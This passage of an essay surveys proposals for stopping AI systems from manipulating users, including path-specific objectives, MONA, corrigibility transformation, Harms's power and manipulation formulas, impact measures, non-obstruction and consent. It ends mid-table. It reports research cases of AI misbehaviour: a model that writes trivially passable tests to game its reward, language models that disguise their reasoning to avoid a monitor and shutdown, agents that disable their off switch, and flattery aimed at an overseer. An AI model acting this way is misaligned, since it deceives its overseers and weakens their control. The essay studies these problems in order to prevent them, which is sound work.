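| Article | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced report | 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 | 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 |
| Angry article | 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |

The app now chooses the balanced report. It still predicts that the angry article might convert her, but it is not rewarded for the extra clicks that would follow. The result depends on the default, and choosing that default is itself a problem.

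An app told to keep Ana's opinions as they are would have a reason to counteract her friends whenever they argued with her about the tax, whereas an indifferent app adjusts to changes that come from elsewhere. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the agent gets there. The short way would earn 10, but somebody is standing on the path, and the agent can clear it by knocking them into the river.

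An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way to the ice cream. An agent that scores each action as though the person were still on the path takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent notices and takes the short way. So it uses what it knows about where the person is, but won't push anyone in to get the ice cream. It also has no reason to help them out of the water.

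### Telling an AI to optimise its user

Arbital's *User maximization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a related rule for people who write objectives. If an AI optimises over options that include its dealings with a user, its designers have told it to optimise the user. The entry's example is a seemingly obedient AI that picks whatever policy makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable in the formula, the AI can also improve its chances by getting the user to give easier ones, such as asking for a limerick when they had wanted a novel.

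The remedy is to make the instructions a constant outside the formula. Taken literally, this goes too far, because an AI whose instructions were fixed on Monday would keep writing the novel after the user lost interest on Tuesday. The AI should respond when he changes his mind but gain nothing by causing the change, just as the agent with the ice cream responds when somebody falls into the river by accident.

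Arbital's rule applies to many objectives. If an AI's reward depends on the user's rating at the end of a conversation, the user's judgement is part of the formula. The same is true if the reward depends on whether the user renews a subscription. The rule even applies to a well-meant objective such as the user's health, because the AI could improve it by changing what the user enjoys eating.

### Training AI to be indifferent

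Some recent work trains or designs AI systems to be indifferent to particular consequences. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to ignore the later rewards of an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a whole task, so it may learn to set something up early that brings it more reward later. Under MONA, each step is scored only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the step turned out.

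In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it scored well while writing poor programs. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote much better programs.

MONA protects people less well than it protects software tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making the overseer think an action will turn out well. They add that MONA can't prevent flattery within a single reply. This limitation might be tolerable while an AI needs a long campaign to change someone's mind, but a superintelligence might be able to do it in one reply.

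In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make an AI indifferent to whether humans change its goal or shut it down. The AI is given the ability to refuse either one without penalty. Each action earns the reward the AI would expect if it took that action and refused, even if it actually accepts, and accepting adds a small bonus. The AI gains nothing by talking people out of a shutdown, because it already gets credit for the work it would have done if it had stayed on.

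This worked in simple simulations in which an agent crosses a grid and may receive a shutdown request on the way. When Hudson put a version of the goal in language models' prompts, they disguised their written reasoning far less often to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. But the new goal doesn't strictly discourage an action that prevents a shutdown if the action takes no effort or sacrifice. Disabling an off switch usually takes some effort, but a superintelligence might need none to choose, from two equally useful sentences, the one that happens to keep its user away from the switch.

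In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI with no stake in what anyone does with its answers. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, including statements about what will happen when people read its answer. It learns only from a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards an answer for the effects it has after release. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The work is theoretical, and they specify what the data processing must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm.

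A filter withholds any of the Predictor's answers that would raise the probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be if the system gave no answer. A foreseen effect can therefore be a reason to withhold an answer but never a reason to give one. This departs from Armstrong's criterion, which requires indifference to such effects. The departure is an improvement, because a strictly indifferent butler would serve Petrov eggs if he preferred them, even if serving them would start a nuclear war.

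Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse out of their argument. A campaign manager, for example, could ask the Predictor which of a thousand paragraphs would be most likely to change a particular voter's mind. The Predictor would not be trying to influence the election, but its truthful answer would help the manager do so. The filter would block the answer only if the designers had counted manipulating a voter as a harm, which would require a definition of manipulation.

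### Influence that nobody aimed

A system that is indifferent to changing people can still influence them a lot. Suppose that Ana, as she is now, has a 70 percent chance of clicking on the angry article. Its path-specific score rises to 4.7, against 4.6 for the balanced report, so the app shows her the angry article, which still has an even chance of converting her. The app predicts this effect, but the score gives it no weight, so a difference of a tenth of a click decides which article she sees.

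Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the content someone finds most interesting may also radicalise them. They say indifference is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. This reason is weaker if one AI supplies most of what a person reads.

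They also tested path-specific objectives in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, since it kept showing people the same topics.

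In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong wrote that indifference and similar techniques could at best turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction move someone a hundred steps, while a hundred equal pushes in random directions along a line typically move them about ten, the square root of a hundred. This is a big reduction, but nothing pulls the person back towards where they started, and the typical distance keeps growing with more pushes. If one AI gives the same unaimed push to a million people, those pushes won't cancel out across society either.

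Armstrong's story of a billionaire shows that a choice can have large effects that nobody intended. In one version, the billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums, though he won't have time to look through them all. A scheming valet would put flattering pictures of his favourite nephew on top. An indifferent one might bring whichever albums were nearest, and a grandnephew could lose a fortune because of how somebody had arranged a shelf. Armstrong thinks the valet should pick a representative selection of photos or ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by. Either way, the valet has to care what the billionaire will learn from the pictures.

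Aiming only at accuracy doesn't always avoid the problem. If a student asks an AI how likely she is to finish her degree, hearing 90 percent might encourage her enough to make that forecast accurate, while hearing 20 percent might discourage her enough to make that one accurate. The AI may have no preference between these futures, but it will help bring one about.

### The teacher objection

If designers treated everything in a person's mind as delicate, an AI adviser could get no credit for its advice, and neither could the program that chooses a pupil's maths exercises. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) makes this objection to indifference. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI with motivations loosely modelled on human ones, thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover true things and explain them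 to us. He doubts that such an AI could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether its listeners understood. He wants it to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to clear up the confusion.

Such an AI chooses its words for their effect on people's minds. Even if it aims only to change their beliefs, it will also affect their desires, because what people want depends partly on what they believe.

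One reader of the essay suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood a strong argument and still dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias.

The test from Everitt and colleagues supports this reply. For example, an AI might advise a woman who is deciding whether to have back surgery, and be rewarded if she can state the odds and explain the best reasons on each side. In the diagram, arrows run from the AI's explanation to her understanding, and from her understanding to both the reward and her decision. No arrow runs from her decision to the reward, so the AI has a control incentive over what she understands but not over whether she has the operation. A teacher can therefore care whether a pupil understands without caring what the pupil does next, which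 answers part of Byrnes's objection.

It doesn't answer the part about desires. Two explanations might inform the woman equally well, but give her a 70 percent chance of choosing surgery after one and a 40 percent chance after the other. The AI has no reason to prefer either, so it will choose on some irrelevant basis, such as length. Her understanding gives her some protection, because a person who can argue both sides is probably harder to sway by presentation alone.

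Some kinds of understanding may also be inseparable from desire. Fully understanding what ten years of back pain are like might involve dreading them. An AI that aimed to give patients this understanding would then be aiming to make them dread the pain, which would give them a motive for surgery. Its designers would have to decide whether a vivid sense of the pain belongs in the test, and either decision would influence what patients choose.

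Another reader asked how the disagreeable nerd differs from a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory, who also wants people to understand. Neither can easily tell which of the two they are. An AI that judges understanding by its own view of the evidence will pass on its mistakes. Dai had a similar fear about its moral philosophy.

A third reader would let an AI influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often ignoring what follows from those beliefs. For example, an AI helping a company write rules for its models would explain the relevant considerations, but would not frame them to get the rule it favoured. If it thought the likely rule was a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why. The reader accepted that this approach might make the AI's help worse. But the AI could still openly express concern about outcomes, which strict indifference would not allow. A more basic problem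 is that Byrnes has no good idea how to install such abstract goals in the kind of AI he studies.

It would also be hard to check that an AI was neutral about people's choices. Another comment on the essay proposed checking whether the outcome depends on the person. If everyone an AI talks to comes away wanting pink ponies, including people who hated horses, the AI is aiming at pink ponies. By the same reasoning, a neutral medical adviser should sometimes leave a dancer and an office worker with the same injury wanting different treatments. But if an operation hardly ever works, an honest explanation will lead almost everyone to refuse it, and the adviser will look as though it had steered them. To tell honest advice from steering in that case, we would want to know what the patients would have chosen if they had never spoken to the adviser.

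## Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

To judge the adviser whose patients nearly all refuse an operation, we could compare those patients with similar ones who never spoke to the adviser, which would show how much the advice changed their choices. We could also compare patients who started out wanting different things, to see whether their own wishes affected what they chose. We can make these comparisons without knowing what the adviser was trying to do, which helps if it is a superintelligence whose aims are hard to read. But both require a prediction about something that didn't happen, and the AI being judged may be the only party able to make it.

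### Blue shoes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks of manipulation as steering a person to a result that doesn't depend on what the person wanted. Suppose a shopper asks an AI to help him choose a pair of shoes. If he would have bought blue ones whichever colour he liked before asking, the AI has probably manipulated him. An AI that only informed him would have helped him act on his preferences, so he would probably have bought red shoes if he had liked red.

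One reader objected that a shop could get the same result by telling a shopper that it has only blue shoes in stock, which might be true. A shopper who hates blue can still leave without buying anything, so the result depends on what he wants, which partly answers the objection. But this answer doesn't apply to the adviser's patients, who all have the same good reason to refuse the operation. In such cases Turner's test can't distinguish honest advice from manipulation.

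A manipulator can also pass the test. In a comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, one reader imagines an AI that notices whether someone responds better to pink ponies or magenta mermaids, then manipulates them towards that one. The person's preferences affect the result, but much less than they would with honest advice. An AI could even reverse the effect of preferences, by sending people who like red home with green shoes and people who like green home with red ones. A better test would measure how much wanting something helps people get it, not just whether the result depends on what they want.

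### Queen Alice's supper

Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, proposed such a measure in 2024 and called it power. His example is a queen named Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite dish 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent.

Suppose the servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time, and each of the other two dishes 15 percent of the time. She then gets pizza on 64.5 percent of evenings, and cake and broccoli on 17.75 percent each. Her average supper is worth

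0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

Some of this is luck, since Alice would sometimes get pizza even if she had no say. To subtract the luck, Harms imagines that the order came from someone with random tastes, but still scores the meal by Alice's tastes. Each dish is then equally likely to arrive, and the average supper is worth (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3. Alice's power is the difference between this and the average when she places the order, about 31. If the servants always obey, her average supper is worth 70 and her power rises to about 57.

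Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her face. She has pizza every evening, so she eats better than she did with obedient servants, but her power is 0.

The reason is that Harms's measure isolates the effect of her order. It is

power = E[v(meal) if her order reflects v and her face reflects v′] − E[v(meal) if both reflect v′]

Here v stands for Alice's real tastes, v′ for tastes drawn at random, and E for the average. Her face reflects the random tastes in both halves, so the only difference between them is her order. Servants who look only at her face will bring the same meals in both halves, so the difference is zero. If Alice decides one evening to give up pizza, she will get pizza anyway. She gets what she wants only while the servants read her correctly, and she can't correct them if they don't.

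The measure also catches the blue shoes case. If an AI could make anyone order pizza, whatever their tastes, the order would be the same in both halves and Alice's power would again be 0, even though the real Alice loves pizza and would be happy with her supper.

The random tastes have to come from a distribution that Harms fixes in advance and that gives more weight to simpler tastes. If they came from the tastes Alice was likely to have, an AI could usually increase her measured power by making her values more random.

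About a year later, Harms reported a serious flaw in the measure. Because it subtracts the second half of the formula, an AI can increase the difference by making the second half worse. Suppose the servants look at both Alice's face and her order, and bring gruel, worth −100 to everyone, if the two match, but otherwise obey the order. In the first half, her order matches her randomly drawn face a third of the time, so the average supper is worth 13.3. In the second half, they match 90 percent of the time, and the average is −88.7. Her measured power is therefore 102, although the real Alice, whose face and orders usually agree, eats gruel nine evenings in ten.

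| What the servants do | Alice's average supper | Her power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey 70 percent of the time | 44.5 | 31 |
| Always obey | 70 | 57 |
| Read her face and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 |
| Bring gruel when her face and order match | −92 | 102 |

Harms considered dropping the second half of the formula. He worried that an AI with unclear instructions would then act on whatever goals people typically have, perhaps by gathering power for itself until someone clarified what they wanted. He concluded that the formula was useful only as a warning. Nobody should train a powerful AI to maximise it, though the idea behind it, that people's choices should affect what they get, doesn't depend on this formula.

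### Changing what Alice wants

Even without this flaw, a measure of power can't rule out brainwashing. Suppose broccoli is cheap, and the AI that runs Alice's household talks her into loving it and hating pizza. Broccoli is now worth 80 to her and pizza −50. The servants always obey, so she usually orders broccoli and gets it. Her power is still about 57, because Harms calculates a person's overall power by averaging over all the values she might have had, regardless of which she really has. The AI has made Alice want what was convenient to give her without reducing her power. Harms points out that an AI that aimed only to empower people would reshape their values whenever doing so increased their power.

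Whether Turner's test catches this depends on when it starts. If it starts before the AI speaks to Alice, she ends up with broccoli whatever she liked to begin with, so the test catches it. If it starts afterwards, her supper depends on her preferences, as it should, so the test misses it.

Harms therefore adds the other comparison, between the values people end up with and the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. His formula is

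manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)) − 1

Here π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the inaction policy. Empowerment is the person's expected power under π minus that under π₀, so max(0, −empowerment) is the power she loses because of the AI, or 0 if she loses none. P(V|π) gives the probability of each set of values she might have if the AI follows its policy, and P(V|π₀) gives the corresponding probabilities if it does nothing. Sim measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they don't overlap. An AI that doesn't change her values or take power from her scores 1/1 − 1 = 0.

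Suppose that if the AI does nothing, Alice has a 20 percent chance of coming to care deeply about animals. The AI teaches her the history of philosophy, which raises the chance to 50 percent without affecting her power. Harms suggests one way to measure similarity, based on a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sim = exp(−[0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8)]) = 0.8

The AI's manipulation score is (1 + 0) / 0.8 − 1 = 0.25. In a second case, the AI changes her values by the same amount and also reduces her power by one unit, so its score is (1 + 1) / 0.8 − 1 = 1.5.

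The size of the second score depends heavily on the units used to measure power. If they were a hundred times finer, the same loss would count as 100 units and the score would be about 125. Harms acknowledges that he doesn't know the right units. The formula also gives a positive score to an AI that locks Alice in a tower and leaves her values alone, though most people would call that coercion.

More basically, the formula doesn't account for how the AI changed her values. If the AI had raised the chance from 20 to 50 percent by making her feel guilty every evening, it would have scored the same 0.25 as the philosophy teacher. Harms admits that his measure discourages even teaching the history of philosophy, and that he knows of no better one that would allow the kinds of growth people want.

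### Plans and values

Byrnes thought this was worse than Harms had admitted, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the comparison applies only to what people ultimately value. Harms would let an AI tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs.

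This distinction helps the honest adviser. Her patients still want to be free of pain, as they did before they spoke to her. They have only learned that the operation probably won't help, so they have changed their plans but not their values. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

The line between changing someone's plans and changing their values is clear when an AI tells them a shop is closed, but less clear when it describes a pig farm. An accurate description gives people facts, and it may also make them care more about pigs. Harms worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts, so he wouldn't excuse it just because every fact was true. But if the AI withholds the description to protect his present values, it keeps him ignorant of something he might want to know. A superintelligence could predict which facts would change his values, so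 if it tried to protect them this way, it would withhold more than a less perceptive AI would.

### The rescued vase

Harms thinks his measure could even lead an AI to undo what it had taught. Suppose Alice reads a book because the AI recommended it, and comes to care about animals. She now differs more from the person she would have been if the AI had done nothing. The AI could reduce its manipulation score by talking her out of her new concern.

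Researchers who study impact measures have met this problem in a simpler form. An impact measure is a score for how much an AI changes the world, which designers can use to penalise side effects they forgot to forbid. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues consider an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an unbroken vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It might therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and then get rid of the vase.

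Using the starting state as the baseline would not help. As *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes, an AI could then be penalized for changes it didn't cause. For people, the starting state would be their values on the day the AI arrived. The AI would have a reason to stop a teenager from outgrowing his opinions, even if it had no influence on the change.

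Turner and colleagues instead compare acting with not acting at each step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing means leaving it where it is, so breaking it would count as a new change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that in small simulated worlds, agents with a stepwise baseline had no incentive to undo their work in this way, and most of the best-performing combinations used one.

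A stepwise baseline would start from Alice as she is today. If she already cares about animals, talking her out of it would count as influence, so the AI would no longer gain by undoing what it taught her.

### Protecting people from other manipulators

Wei Dai raised a different objection, that Harms's formula seems to stop an AI from defending people against manipulation by others, perhaps even if they ask it to. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, a cult would recruit Alice and she would adopt its values. Those values are then the baseline, so an AI that warns her away from the cult moves her values further from the baseline and gets a higher manipulation score.

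Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't let Alice use general tools, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, it might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would have influenced her if it had done nothing. He had already noticed a related long-run problem, which is that if an AI did nothing, its owners would probably shut it down and build a replacement. If the replacement would then have changed the owners' values, the original AI would have a reason to make the same changes itself.

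He replied by shortening the inaction to a single moment. In his version, the AI tosses a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the coin freezes it for that minute. The baseline is what Alice would value if the coin had just frozen the AI. A cult could hardly ever recruit her in one minute, so the baseline is close to what she values now. The AI could build her a fortress if she asked for one, even if the fortress eventually made her values very different from what they would have been without help.

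Shortening the comparison gives a patient manipulator an opportunity. Suppose the AI raises the chance that Alice will come to care about animals from 20 to 50 percent, one percentage point a day, and each day's score compares a lesson with a day of silence. The measure of similarity that gave 0.8 for the whole change barely registers a change of one point. The thirty daily scores add up to about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for the same change made all at once. A different measure of similarity might penalise small steps more heavily. But any baseline that starts from who Alice is today already includes every change the AI made before today.

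Another reader suggested that Harms replace inaction as the standard with an ordinary amount of influence. If Alice asks an AI to teach her philosophy, most ways of doing so would change her views somewhat. Under this standard, the AI should choose a typical way, without trying to keep her views exactly as they were or choosing explanations to change them more than usual. If it wasn't sure how much influence she wanted, it could ask her.

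Harms thought this was promising but worried about how an AI would use its allowance. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its users into holding certain values. The AI could sell the propagandist all the influence that Alice had allowed for her philosophy lessons. It would change her no more than a typical teacher does, but toward the propagandist's values. What counts as typical may also change if most people learn philosophy from the same AI.

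Some philosophers and alignment researchers would choose a more demanding baseline, such as the idealised version of the person that Armstrong considers in *The limits of corrigibility*. Using this idealised baseline requires deciding what makes a version of the person ideal.

### Preserving what people can do

Another way to avoid judging changes in people's values is to look at how an AI changes what somebody is able to do. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues use to protect the vase, applies this idea to the AI's own abilities. Designers give the AI a number of extra goals, which needn't be anything they want it to achieve. At each step, they penalise it for changing how well it could pursue those goals:

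penalty = |Q₁(act) − Q₁(do nothing)| + |Q₂(act) − Q₂(do nothing)| + …

Here Q₁ is how well the AI could do at the first extra goal from then on, Q₂ is how well it could do at the second, and so on. The designers scale the penalty and subtract it from the AI's ordinary reward.

The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising only decreases could give an AI a reason to preserve particular capabilities. The 2018 tests included an example in a simulated world where the agent had an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, while those penalised for any difference left it alone. An agent that would otherwise be switched off gains a great deal of ability by disabling the switch, so penalising gains discourages it from doing so.

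This method would discourage some manipulation. An AI that turned a bank manager into a devoted follower would become better able to pursue almost any goal, so it would receive a large penalty. But persuading Alice to love broccoli might hardly affect what the AI can do, so the penalty would be small. The method could also discourage good advice. If an honest warning led a government to trust the AI more, the AI might gain as much ability as it would by manipulating the government. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about impact measures in general, since good advice and manipulation can both have large effects on what people try to do.

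Turner also proposed a condition, called non-obstruction, that concerns the person's abilities instead of the AI's. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on doesn't leave a person worse at achieving any of them:

V(goal, AI on) ≥ V(goal, AI off), for every goal in the set

V is how well a person with that goal would do, given how such a person would really behave. Nobody has to know which goal the person has. The condition also doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, so it can apply to a system without intentions.

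Turner illustrates the condition with a small game, adapted here to Alice's supper. Alice can make herself pizza or cake when the AI is off. When it is on, the AI decides what she eats, and it can also make a soufflé, which she can't. If it always makes the soufflé, it obstructs her when she prefers pizza or cake. If it always makes pizza, it obstructs her when she prefers cake. Any fixed supper obstructs some preference she might have, so the AI has to let her choice affect what she gets. For a set of goals this broad, non-obstruction rules out the AI that sells everyone blue shoes.

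Whether non-obstruction rules out brainwashing depends on how we interpret V. Suppose Alice loves pizza and the AI makes her prefer broccoli. If V measures what she ends up with, judged by her original tastes, the AI has obstructed her, because she no longer orders pizza. Turner interprets V this way and counts manipulative AIs as obstructive. If V measures only what she could get by ordering it, she has lost nothing, because the servants would still bring her pizza. The stricter interpretation requires us to favor Alice's earlier tastes over her later ones. Carroll and colleagues faced the same choice with their two versions of Bob.

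Even the stricter interpretation allows manipulation that benefits people. An AI might frighten a man into looking after his health, which would leave him better able to achieve nearly everything he wants. The AI would then be non-obstructive for those goals, even if he objects to being manipulated for his own good.

Non-obstruction also depends on what would happen if the AI were off. If a hostile AI would otherwise soon destroy humanity, an AI that killed everyone first might obstruct almost nobody. If turning on a friendly AI set off a nuclear bomb through a chain of accidents, the friendly AI would count as obstructive. Turner accepts these odd results because the condition is about an AI's actual effects. Similarly, if every other AI on the market would have manipulated Alice more, an AI that manipulated her a little less could count as non-obstructive.

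### When doing nothing changes people

Most of these measures treat inaction as neutral. The stepwise baseline never penalizes an agent for not acting, which Turner and colleagues list as an advantage. This makes sense for a robot near a vase, since the vase is usually safe if the robot keeps still, but it makes less sense for an AI that people already rely on.

Suppose a woman has consulted the same AI before every big decision for two years. One night she asks whether to accept a job abroad, and she has to answer by morning. The AI foresees that she will accept if it helps her think the decision through. If it doesn't reply, she will assume it disapproves and decline. If the baseline is inaction, an honest reply counts as influence because it changes her decision, but silence doesn't, so an AI that wanted her to stay could get its way by not replying. A measure based only on what she ultimately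 values might count neither the reply nor the silence as influence.

It is also unclear whether doing nothing means that the AI ignores tonight's question, that it shut down a month ago, or that nobody ever built it. If it had shut down a month ago, she might have asked her sister. If it had never existed, she might be used to making such decisions alone. The estimate of how much the AI influenced her is different for each baseline, and the last requires predicting two years of a life she didn't lead. Dai raised this difficulty when he asked Harms what the inaction policy would imply about the rest of the world, and therefore about how people's values would develop.

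We could instead use the AI's usual behaviour as the baseline, so that ignoring her would count as an action. But then its two years of advice would count as neutral, even if it had used them to make her dependent on it. The choice of baseline also matters when Armstrong's butler decides whether to serve a single breakfast. If the butler knew that a hungry Petrov would report the missiles, it could withhold his breakfast, and under a baseline of inaction this would count as leaving his decision alone.

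## Consent, and which version of the person gives it

The butler could ask Petrov for permission to choose his breakfast for its effect on his judgement. If Petrov agrees, he can hardly complain afterwards, and nobody has to work out what he would have decided if he hadn't eaten. Permission makes the same kind of difference in surgery, where operating on a patient without it is usually assault. If consent is the criterion, premise 5 of the argument from foreseen influence is false, because picking how a person changes isn't manipulation if the person has agreed to it.

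Petrov's agreement counts for little if he didn't understand the question or couldn't realistically have refused. If the porridge changes what he thinks about being influenced by it, his answer also depends on whether the butler asks before or after breakfast.

### What valid consent requires

In medicine and research, consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, and agrees voluntarily. These conditions are all harder to meet when one side is far more capable than the other.

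Suppose a man asks an AI to help him become less anxious. The AI knows a course of daily conversations that would probably work, but it foresees that he would also become less careful with money and lose interest in two of his friends. A doctor would list the main risks and the alternatives. The AI may foresee thousands of effects, far more than the man could read about, so it has to select which to mention. If it knows how each selection would affect his answer, it chooses whether he consents when it chooses what to tell him. Requiring it to mention whatever a reasonable patient would want to know limits its choice, but it still controls the order and the wording.

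Patients can consent to surgery if they understand what might happen to them, even if they don't understand the surgery itself. Most people can imagine walking with a limp, but it is harder to imagine having a different outlook. The man can understand the sentence "you will care less about these friends" without knowing what it would be like not to miss them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences of this kind transformative, because they change people's priorities and can't be fully grasped in advance. When a child is too young to understand a medical trial, researchers ask for the child's agreement and a parent's permission. Nobody could act as the parent for an adult dealing with a superintelligence, except perhaps another AI, and the adult would then have to judge that AI's advice.

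An AI could avoid threats and pressure and still know which requests the man will grant. He might refuse the conversations if it proposed them on a good morning, and accept them after a bad night. Even without such foresight, asking repeatedly would make a yes much more likely. If he had a one in ten chance of agreeing each time, the AI would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one yes in 22 attempts.

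Consent protects people largely because they might refuse. Researchers who don't know whether volunteers will agree have to design a study that people could reasonably accept. An AI that can predict the man's answer could leave its proposal unchanged and wait until he was likely to agree. His agreement would still mean something, since there may be proposals he would refuse at any time and in any wording, but the more persuasive the AI is, the fewer of these there will be. Letting somebody else choose the date and the wording would prevent the AI from exploiting a bad night, but it would not undo the effect of a year of earlier conversations on what he wants.

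Telling people about the influence may not be enough either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that people may not notice when a chatbot is changing their moral judgments. It also cites a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. People who accept an influence after being warned about it may expect to resist it, in which case they have agreed to a weaker effect than the one it has.

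### When people consent, and to what

Consent can be prior (given before the influence begins), continuing (the person can withdraw at any point) or retrospective (given afterwards, by the person the influence has changed). Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if asked, and doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient.

People can also consent to a kind of influence without consenting to its result. A woman who sees a therapist about her fear of flying agrees to talk about it and to face it in small steps. She may later find that she wants to leave her husband, a result she never agreed to. A smoker may do the reverse, wanting the AI to get him to stop but not by frightening him.

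In ordinary therapy, agreeing to the method is usually enough, because therapists have a limited range of techniques, can't predict their clients very well, and see them for perhaps an hour a week. If the woman agrees to "conversation" with a superintelligence, she may have agreed to a method that could produce almost any result. If she agrees only to the result, she has allowed every method that leads to it. She would need to agree to both and set some limit on what else may change.

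Continuing consent protects her if she can notice that something is wrong and leave. But the influence may affect that ability too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI that pursues a person's stated objective while making them less able to revise it. Such a person would never withdraw, even though they could do so at any time.

People sometimes deliberately give up the power to withdraw consent. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. Some people with recurring mental illness sign similar instructions about their treatment. In the paper that introduced Bob, Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

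Ulysses is an easy case because the Sirens' effect was temporary and he knew about it in advance. Once the ship had passed, he would again be glad of the rope. The woman may have changed her mind for good, perhaps because she has decided that she worries too much about her health. An AI that enforces her first instruction treats her present wishes as temporary. It also matters who proposed the arrangement, because an AI that foresaw her change of mind could persuade her to bind herself on the last day she would still agree.

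A superintelligence could rely on hypothetical consent, predicting whether a person would agree to something without asking her. But her answer may depend on how the question is worded, what mood she is in and what she knows, and somebody has to choose these before anyone can predict what she would say. If the AI chooses them, it can pick a version of the question to which she would say yes.

### A model of someone who changes

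Carroll and colleagues built their model to make the problem of timing exact. They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability that each action leads to each new state of the world and of the person's mind
- R_θ, a reward function for each state of mind θ

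A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person scores events, such as beliefs, moods and values. Most models of AI training use one fixed reward function to score everything. Here, each version of the person can score every event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state of mind.

An AI's policy π influences the person if the probabilities of the states of mind they pass through differ from those under the inaction policy π₀:

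P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

This definition has the difficulties of treating inaction as neutral. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense. Besides the scores for exposure (−100 from the original Bob, 100 from the converted one), each step without exposure scores 10 with the original Bob and −100 with the converted one. Over three steps, the totals are:

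| Who does the scoring | AI exposes Bob each time | AI does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original Bob | −300 | 30 |
| The converted Bob | 300 | −300 |
| Whichever Bob exists at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Whichever Bob exists at the end | 300 | 30 |

With step-by-step scoring, two steps of exposure would total only 0, compared with 20 for inaction, so conversion doesn't outscore inaction until the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can be in two states of mind and can't return from the second. If the person would be more satisfied on average in the second state than they could ever be in the first, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises these step-by-step scores will bring about the change.

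The other main example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every step of that life at −10.

### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI for dealing with people who change. Each objective amounts to a view about whose consent counts. The table assumes that both men begin in their original state.

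| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
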